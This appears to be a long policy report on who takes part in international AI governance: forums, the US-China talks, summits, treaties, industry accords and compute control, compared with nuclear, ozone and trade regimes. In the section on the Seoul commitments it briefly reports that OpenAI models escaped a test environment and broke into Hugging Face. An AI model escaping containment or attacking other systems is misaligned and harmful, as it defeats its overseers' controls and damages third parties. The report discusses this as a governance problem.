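This model requires a product that customs officers can identify, a few large producers, and nearly all the important markets inside the agreement. No government has challenged the trade ban at the WTO. Unlike retaliation under WTO rules, the ban can be imposed without first winning a case.

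### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The next year seven exporting countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Canada, met privately in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. This group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding. Each member applies them through its own export licences, which governments also use to control AI chips.

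Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have required most buyers to open all their nuclear sites to international inspectors. A country that refuses breaks no agreement with the group but has trouble buying reactors and fuel. India refused. It has little uranium of its own, and in the years before 2008 a fuel shortage kept its reactors running at little more than half their capacity.

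India told the Security Council in the 2004 debate that controls agreed among "a select few countries" often denied technology to responsible ones. Pakistan, also outside the group, complained that it did not accommodate the reality of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The group's rules spread anyway. Resolution 1540 requires every state to control exports but does not list the goods, and South Africa pointed to the group's lists as the kind of definition a government needs. A ministry without its own list can copy the suppliers' list.

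The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not stop India or Pakistan from building weapons. Both tested them in 1998, and A. Q. Khan's network had bought much of what Pakistan needed from private firms abroad. The group's rules probably did more to slow other programmes, and they made inspections a normal condition of buying a reactor.

In September 2008 the United States persuaded the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India. In return, India had promised to put its civilian reactors under inspection, continue its pause in nuclear testing and follow the group's export guidelines. India thus agreed to follow rules it had no part in writing and still cannot help change. It applied to join in 2016, but China has opposed its admission on the ground that it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

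Pakistan got no exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, but China kept building reactors there after joining the group in 2004, arguing that earlier contracts covered them. Pakistan could therefore expand its nuclear power while refusing full inspections. The group can constrain a country only if every major supplier refuses to sell to it, and a large economy that all of them want as a customer can negotiate its own terms.

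| Device | Who wrote the rules | What a refusing state risks | Record | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary law | Whoever negotiated the treaty that others follow | Little, if it objects early and consistently | Slow and often disputed | Years of consistent practice |
| Resolutions 1373 and 1540 | The United States, then the other permanent members | Breach of the UN Charter, but no automatic penalty | Nearly all states report; many struggle to comply | No veto, and help for poorer states |
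| FATF lists | The G7 and other early members | Costlier banking and loss of reputation | Many countries changed their laws; the reason is disputed | A trusted assessor, and states that need foreign capital |
| Montreal Protocol | Mainly the United States and the European Community | Loss of trade in the chemicals and related products | Every UN member joined | Few producers, substitutes and money for poorer states |
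| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Seven exporting countries | Loss of reactors and fuel | Inspections became normal; India and Pakistan still armed | All major suppliers acting together |

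## Who has been invited to negotiate on AI so far

Since 2019, governments have written AI texts in groups ranging from two states to the whole United Nations. Only two of the texts in the table are treaties. None of the texts written since 2019 creates a legal obligation for a state that has not accepted it, and no AI agreement includes a measure like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties.

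| Forum | Who took part | Who chose them | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | 2 states | The two governments | None apparent |
| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | 7 states and the EU | Fixed membership | Voluntary code for companies |
| Call for control of frontier AI, 2026 | 20 national leaders and the European Commission's president | The governments behind it | None |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 28 states and the EU | The British government | None |
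| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 founding signatories | China proposed it, others signed up | Treaty, for states that accept it |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 57 states and the EU | The Council's members, who admitted 11 others | Treaty, for states that ratify it |
| Autonomous weapons talks, 2026 | Open to 128 states | Any party to an older weapons treaty may attend | Agreement to keep talking |
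| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Open to 193 states | The General Assembly | None |

### The United States and China

American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI models, so a deal between their governments could matter more than one among fifty others. The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce Departments. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. China said it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The meeting produced no joint text. In November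 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

Trade negotiators run the new US-China dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said that the first session took place in September 2026 as part of the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, set up the dialogue. Because the same consultations cover tariffs and investment, either side could offer something on AI in return for a trade concession, or let the AI talks lapse when a trade dispute gets worse.

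In its fact sheet on the September summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two sides would "exchange views" in a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and do so again by November. That promise does not commit either government to test a model or delay a release. Berkowitz also found it unclear what each government would have to tell the other through the incident channel. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

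The two governments invited nobody else and had no duty to. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses a classic definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states according to general principles. A deal between two states need not meet that standard, and other governments learn about it from what the two choose to publish.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

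China and the United States have published confusing accounts since President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The article contains no promise about military decisions.

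Bessent described such a promise the next day. He told the broadcaster CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he put it more narrowly: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, while the second might cover only the order that starts an offensive. Neither version defines "involved", and an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is arguably involved.

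Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. The Chinese readout mentioned an "action plan", but it covered the relationship as a whole. The White House had not issued its own readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

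An unwritten agreement can bind states. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties but leaves open the legal force of oral ones. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. That assurance, however, answered a specific Danish request. In the Shenzhen case, only one side has publicly described a military promise, and it has given two versions, so it would be hard to show that either state took on an obligation.

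Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the United States and China need clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans. Otherwise, he expects, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Trump and Xi may discuss the subject again in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

Trump is interested in guardrails with China but not with wider groups. According to VOA, he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China wants both a bilateral channel and larger forums.

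### The G7 code

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when it chaired the G7. The G7's fixed membership determined who took part: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the EU, which also participates in the G7. In October the group published 11 guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code asks developers to test their models before and after release, publish the models' capabilities and limits, and share information about incidents. The code is voluntary for companies, and the governments took on no legal duty to enforce it.

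In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for supporters of the process, which began with 49 countries and regions, including the G7 members. China did not join. The members from outside the G7 joined late and had no part in writing the text, though accepting it placed no burden on them.

The code could still gain influence. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the code. A ministry that wants to regulate AI developers can now copy duties that several large companies already report on, much as a ministry without its own list of nuclear goods can copy the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

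### Twenty leaders without the two largest developers

The call for control of frontier AI came out just before the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. The published text lists 20 national leaders as signatories, while The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counts 21 countries from those regions. The United States and China did not sign.

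The governments that asked for control of frontier models mostly do not govern the companies that make them. They can regulate what those companies sell in their own countries, so Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris Call would give such a declaration some force. They cannot make an American or Chinese laboratory stop training a model at home. The new institution the call proposes to explore could have binding powers over such laboratories only if the two absent governments accepted them.

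### Summits by invitation

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and decided whom to invite. It invited China, which some British politicians opposed. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which imposed no obligations on them. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil and three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). Russia was absent. The declaration warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and the summit led to an international scientific report on the subject.

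Each later summit has had a different host and a different list of signatories. South Korea and the United Kingdom ran the Seoul summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration and a larger group signed a ministers' statement. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign the statement. France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, where about 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. In February 2026 India became the first developing country to host a summit in the series. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained only voluntary initiatives.

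The subject became broader too. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls that many who attended in Paris described the summit as a trade show promoting AI more than a forum on managing it. The Bletchley Declaration also had no binding commitments, and its 28 signatories were easier to gather because its subject was narrow. The hosts' priorities therefore probably shaped the later texts at least as much as the longer guest lists did. France and India both wanted to attract investment and talk about AI's benefits, and by 2025 a new American government had little interest in safety rules.

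These summits resemble a Green Room in that the host chooses the guests without published criteria. Unlike a Green Room, a summit has no full membership that its text will bind. The Bletchley declaration was not binding on any country, invited or not.

Some researchers want invitations to be more predictable. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, compared four ways of choosing participants: the host decides, members qualify under fixed criteria, a core group attends alongside the host's guests, or every country may attend. They consulted organisers of earlier summits and recommended two tracks. A core group would discuss the governance of advanced AI, choose the hosts and set its own agenda. Its members would qualify through criteria such as national AI capabilities, authority over leading developers or expertise. Other countries would attend a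 second track on AI's benefits to the public. This would replace one host's discretion with published criteria, but few developing countries could meet them, and countries on the second track would have no say over the rules for advanced AI.

### The new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. For a year, no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them and counts ten African and twelve Asian signatories. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, though his attendance does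 not make the organisation a United Nations body.

The United States did not sign. It has formed narrower arrangements with its own partners, such as Pax Silica, a group concerned with supplies for AI chips.

The Shanghai group has more than three times as many African members as the Bletchley group had, which suggests that developing countries will join an AI body when they are invited as founding members. As with the WTO's investment agreement, they may have joined more for Chinese technology and investment than out of interest in the group's subject.

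An agreement that creates an organisation can matter more in the long run than a declaration. Whether members of the Shanghai organisation could end up in the position of D, the outside member in the ten-state example, depends on its voting rules and on whether it can make binding decisions. Either way, a state that never joins remains free to refuse.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The treaty requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to complain when it does not. It applies in full to public authorities. For private companies, each party may either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take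 "other appropriate measures", a compromise that suited governments that did not want a treaty to regulate their companies. Parties may also exempt activities that protect national security.

Besides the Council's members and the EU, 11 states took part in the drafting: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. No African state took part, and neither did China or India.

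States that helped write the Council of Europe's AI convention can sign it on the same terms as members such as France or Germany. Any other state outside the Council, such as Kenya, must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited to join, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The WTO's e-commerce agreement is much easier to join late.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the convention had 16 signatories by July 2025. The convention enters into force only three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A government can therefore learn very little from the number of signatures about who has to follow the convention.

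### Talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, for much longer than chatbots. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, said on the podcast Global Dispatches that a UN human rights expert raised the issue in 2013. The next year the talks moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. All 128 parties to the treaty may attend, and they decide by consensus.

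The parties met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control, and Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a deal. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Campaigners said most countries supported work on a treaty and blamed Russia, the United States and others for blocking stronger language.

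No state was kept out of this negotiation, which failed for the same reason as the investment agreement that India blocked in Yaoundé. India could have declined to sign that agreement. The large military powers, however, oppose rules on weapons that they are developing themselves, so a treaty without them would not cover most of those weapons.

In the same month, Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement of Trump's trip. The American position is less contradictory than it looks, because the United States and China can each decide what a private understanding between them means, while a treaty would let over a hundred other states hold both to an agreed text.

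Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the forum, as Canada and other states did for anti-personnel landmines. In 1996, after talks under the same convention had failed to produce a ban, Canada invited willing states to negotiate one. They finished the treaty within about a year, and some 160 states are now parties. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

### What the United Nations offers everyone

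In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two AI bodies. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, which were open to all 193 members. The first body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Candidates answered an open call, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list of members, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality. The panel's job is to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks in an annual report, without telling governments what to do.

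The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Its chairs write a summary of the discussion, so the delegations do not have to agree on a text. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

The agreement of 2025 broke down in February 2026, when the United States called for a vote on the panel's members and voted against them. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Since neither body can make binding rules, the approval did not oblige the United States to follow the panel's advice.

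Governments have repeatedly chosen limited powers for United Nations bodies on AI. Chesterman writes that when they discussed the subject at a 2024 summit, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. The Security Council, the one body that could bind all states, has held debates on AI since July 2023, when an Anthropic executive was among the speakers. In Dwan's view, however, the Council has followed the discussion elsewhere in the UN.

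Wide membership has brought different concerns into the discussion. Dwan helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. She recalled that developing countries, with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind, were suspicious of talk about AI safety and wondered whether it was a way to block their access to a powerful technology. They wanted to discuss development, training and access first. Dwan now sees more agreement that safety deserves attention, but calls this very new.

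More states have accepted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI than any other international text on AI. Members of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in 2021, and the agency has 194 members today. The recommendation is not binding, but Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted all ten of its principles in their own declaration, signed in Santiago, Chile, in 2023.

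### Counting the absent

The best-known figures on participation come from an advisory body to the UN secretary-general. In 2024 it checked which states took part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the United Nations. These were the 2019 OECD and G20 principles, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 G7 statement, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. Seven states took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, identifies the seven as the members of the G7.

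The number of states that took part in all seven texts is less striking than it seems. Only G7 members could take part in the G7's statement, so the number could not have been higher than seven. The number of states that took part in none is more informative, but it depends on leaving out United Nations texts. With UNESCO's recommendation on the list, almost every state would have taken part in at least one.

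The 2026 paper also includes a count from the Global Index for AI Safety. Of the 40 countries covered, only six had signed all five of the international AI safety declarations and initiatives identified as most important in the index. Some of the others may have chosen not to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris.

Okolo and Raji reviewed AI conventions, principles, standards and summits, and recorded which ones "Global Majority" countries had drafted, signed or hosted. They use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They include China but often treat it as an exception. Their information is current to about July 2025.

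Five Global Majority states (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay) had helped draft the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none had signed it by then. Four Global Majority countries (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) belong to the OECD, and five non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay) had accepted its AI principles. Eight of these nine countries are in Latin America, and none are in sub-Saharan Africa.

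Participation was much higher when these countries organised the meeting themselves. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The African Union had adopted its own AI strategy the year before. The strategy includes a category of risk that the EU's AI law lacks, covering risks to African values such as the loss of indigenous knowledge.

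This method is good at showing who was present but gives little information about influence. A state that signed a text may have had no effect on its wording, as several small WTO members found in their own coalitions. An absence is also ambiguous. The five drafters that have not signed the convention were invited and took part, so exclusion does not explain their missing signatures. They may have disliked the result or not got round to signing. Okolo and Raji argue that Global Majority countries should help to originate agreements instead of attending on the sidelines or signing finished texts. Their own evidence suggests that a country may help to draft an agreement and still not want to join it.

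Rules can also affect countries that were not invited to negotiate them. The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU, which puts them in the same position as the company in I that had to pay for a test. Governments elsewhere have also borrowed from the Act. According to Okolo and Raji, draft laws in Brazil, Chile and Mexico sort AI systems by risk in a similar way, though none of these countries had a vote on the Act. They could copy the parts they liked and leave out the rest, which a WTO member cannot do with TRIPS.

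## What AI companies do in the negotiations

Only states and international organisations can become parties to a treaty, so companies have no vote in the negotiations. They can still have a large influence on the text. Much of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, originated in demands that about a dozen American companies made in the 1980s. In 2026, frontier AI companies addressed the Security Council and signed an accord at the White House.

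### How a company reaches the text

A company can advise a delegation. In the ten-state example, A's government may employ nobody who has tested an AI model, so it asks A's largest laboratory what the test should measure. The laboratory's staff may then see drafts that D and J have not seen, and A's delegation presents the staff's suggestions as A's position.

Engineers from companies also sit on the committees that write technical standards. A standard is voluntary until a law refers to it, but WTO rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A committee's wording can therefore become part of the law of a country that sent nobody to the committee.

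Some companies write a promise that governments then endorse. This is quick and gives the company a large say in the wording. Developers also have information that regulators need about how they trained a model, how it behaved in tests and what went wrong. A regulator that wants to set a limit on capability has to ask the developer for this information or learn to test the model without the developer's help.

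### The Intellectual Property Committee

American companies used most of these channels to obtain TRIPS. *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010) describes how they and the US government built the campaign for it together.

The president had appointed Edmund Pratt, the head of the drug company Pfizer, to chair an official committee advising on trade negotiations. The committee argued that weak patent protection abroad was a trade problem. On its advice, the US trade representative created a senior post to cover the subject in 1981. In 1984 Congress made poor protection of intellectual property a ground for trade sanctions under Section 301.

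Officials also had to recruit companies. Film, music and book publishers preferred that the United States directly pressure one country at a time, and lawyers in the field feared that a large negotiation would trade away their clients' interests. The trade representative's office persuaded the publishers in a series of bad-tempered meetings, but they insisted that Washington keep its power to impose sanctions.

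In early 1986 the trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, told Pratt and John Opel of IBM that the European and Japanese governments were under no pressure from their own industries to support the idea. He asked them, "Can you get it?" Pratt and Opel contacted other chief executives and formed the Intellectual Property Committee. Accounts usually give it 12 members, though Sell's lists vary from 11 to 13. Both lists include Pfizer, IBM, Merck, DuPont, Monsanto and General Motors.

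In 1988 the committee and business federations in Europe and Japan gave the GATT Secretariat a joint proposal based on industrialised countries' existing laws. Sell (2003) concludes in *Private Power, Public Law* that these companies got most of what they wanted from the 1994 agreement.

Industry also supplied the figures for losses from copying. *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* (2004), by the British campaigning research group The Corner House, explains how an alliance of copyright businesses estimated these losses. Each year it asked member companies where they were having problems, and their offices around the world sent in figures. The offices had reason to report high figures, because a small one would have made their country a low priority for the US government and because local managers could blame copying for poor sales. Government reports repeated the estimates, which people then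 treated as established fact. Sell also found that American officials relied heavily on industry's figures and that their reports may have exaggerated the harm.

The United States backed the demands with trade sanctions. In October 1988 it raised tariffs on Brazilian goods by $39 million because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. Brazil began drafting a patent law in 1990, and the United States lifted the tariffs that July. Brazil and India had wanted to keep the subject in the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency where American proposals had repeatedly failed. By the late 1980s, according to Sell, developing countries were in effect choosing between a GATT agreement and further American sanctions.

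The companies helped shape TRIPS, but governments did more than sign it. The companies succeeded because the US government wanted the same thing and had a market that other countries needed. Sell doubts that they would have achieved much if their home country had been Burma. Pfizer also led a campaign for investment rules in the same round of talks and was disappointed by the result. *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman 2015) collects the negotiators' recollections, which describe alliances between rich and poor countries and a text that accommodated several competing interests.

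Sell thinks that some negotiators from developing countries did not understand what they were accepting. South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025) instead argues that developing countries resisted broad rules because they knew they were behind in science and technology. Both are probably true, but of different countries, since India and Brazil had experts and most other developing countries did not.

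### The Seoul commitments

At the 2024 Seoul summit, the host governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by 16 companies. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Governments could advise on the thresholds, but the companies set them, and the commitments gave nobody the power to enforce them.

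METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve published frameworks by the end of 2025, so a good number of companies had not kept even the easiest promise, which was to publish one. The promise to stop is much harder to keep. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts believed the incident might have reached the level that OpenAI's own policy calls "critical". OpenAI has pledged to pause development at that level until it has better controls. The company, which decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold, had deactivated the unreleased model but had not confirmed whether the incident qualified.

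### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, about a week after that disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Of these, 267 did not give their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

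The letter is about AI systems that do more and more of the work of building their successors. The signatories feared that this could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anybody to slow down. Such tools would have to let each company check that its competitors had slowed down.

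The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the signatories' reason, which is that companies and countries both face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That is hard to reconcile with the promise several of the signatories' employers made at Seoul to stop on their own if a model became too dangerous. The letter doesn't withdraw the promise, but its signatories admit that keeping it would be hard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

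American politicians disagreed about who should act. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Gottheimer backed the petition and called for mandatory rules. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws asked the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026). If the companies did, a few private firms would decide how fast a technology develops for everybody. They might also face problems under competition law, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

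### Six days in September

France convened a Security Council session on AI on 23 September 2026, and Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, addressed it. The Council may invite anyone it considers competent to give it information, so the executives could speak but had no vote.

Amodei made the most specific requests. He asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify the results, and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

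The US government did not support them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same session that international bodies should share best practices and not set up a global regulatory scheme. The next evening, Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos attended a White House dinner with Trump and Xi.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI develop models, and Nvidia makes chips. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

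1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

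Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, which also reported that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. The text acknowledges that these steps may later become law. The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards themselves. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord's four layers set no level of risk at which a company must stop.

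The White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They also aim to hold the first board committee meetings by 31 January.

Six days after asking for common international testing standards, Amodei signed an accord under which American companies will write their own standards. The companies that wanted TRIPS had a government willing to threaten other countries on their behalf. The US government does not want the international AI rules that Amodei and Altman asked for, and without its support their requests have not led to a negotiation.

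Not every American company has the same access. In August the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss the government's rules for frontier models. It kept the rulebook private, and smaller laboratories were unhappy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists AI companies, consumers and religious organisations among the groups the force will work with, but no foreign governments.

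### How a promise reaches users abroad

The accord places no obligation on other countries, but it will affect people in them because a developer usually offers the same model in many countries. If a company keeps its promise on cyberattacks by training its model to refuse questions about breaking into computers, the model will also refuse a security researcher in Nairobi who needs the answer to protect a hospital. Kenya's government had no part in the accord and cannot change the model.

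Delangue told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, his company defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The restrictions may have been sensible, since knowledge that helps a defender can also help an attacker, but the developers' own employees decided what to restrict.

Companies also decide who gets a model at all. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The European Commission had to reach an agreement with Anthropic before it could use the model, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported. The EU is one of the world's largest markets, and a small country would have far less to bargain with. (Governments restrict foreign access to models too, but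 this was the company's own decision.)

Such a choice binds users less if they can turn to another supplier. In The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a defence and technology adviser noted that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Anybody can download these models and run or modify them without the developer's permission, and promises made only by American companies do not cover them. Users can therefore avoid rules they had no say in, and so can anybody who wants to misuse a model.

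### Should companies be in the room?

The practical argument for including companies is that they understand the models and only they can change them. Without their help, a government could easily write a test that measures the wrong thing or a rule that nobody can carry out. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the White House accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Zuckerberg, who signed it, called it "a significant positive step", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

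Critics mostly point to the conflict of interest. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. In his remark about San Francisco, Altman conceded a further point, that no voters chose the people who run the laboratories.

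The conflict of interest looks different from the one over TRIPS, when the Intellectual Property Committee wanted foreign governments to take on duties that would earn its members money. Amodei is asking for rules that would restrict his own company, which makes his warnings more credible. Still, large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones, and a slowdown would favor whichever company was ahead when it began. The industry is also divided. A few days before the employees' letter, Nvidia and other large firms urged Washington not to ban open-source models.

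Companies' knowledge is a good reason to question them and demand their test results, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the thresholds and the auditors. In the 1980s, American officials could do little to check the loss figures that companies gave them, and those figures helped justify sanctions. Kratsios wants governments to build their own expertise, and the Indian Express columnist wants India to strengthen its AI Safety Institute so that Indian evaluators help shape the tests. A country that can test models itself can challenge a company's account even if it was never invited to a negotiation, while other countries will have to rely on whatever the six companies and their auditors choose to publish.

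## How control of chips changes who can be bound

A government that wants to test AI models for itself needs compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. A state without enough chips has to buy or rent them on the supplier's terms, as J had to for its hospitals in the ten-state example. In 2026 the United States put new conditions on foreign data centres and briefly cut foreigners off from two American models, and neither step was based on a treaty.

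### Where the compute is and who owns it

An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the US share at about 75% and China's at 15%. It covered the supercomputers its researchers could identify, while the newer estimate covers chip deliveries, so the lower newer figure for China does not necessarily mean its share has fallen.

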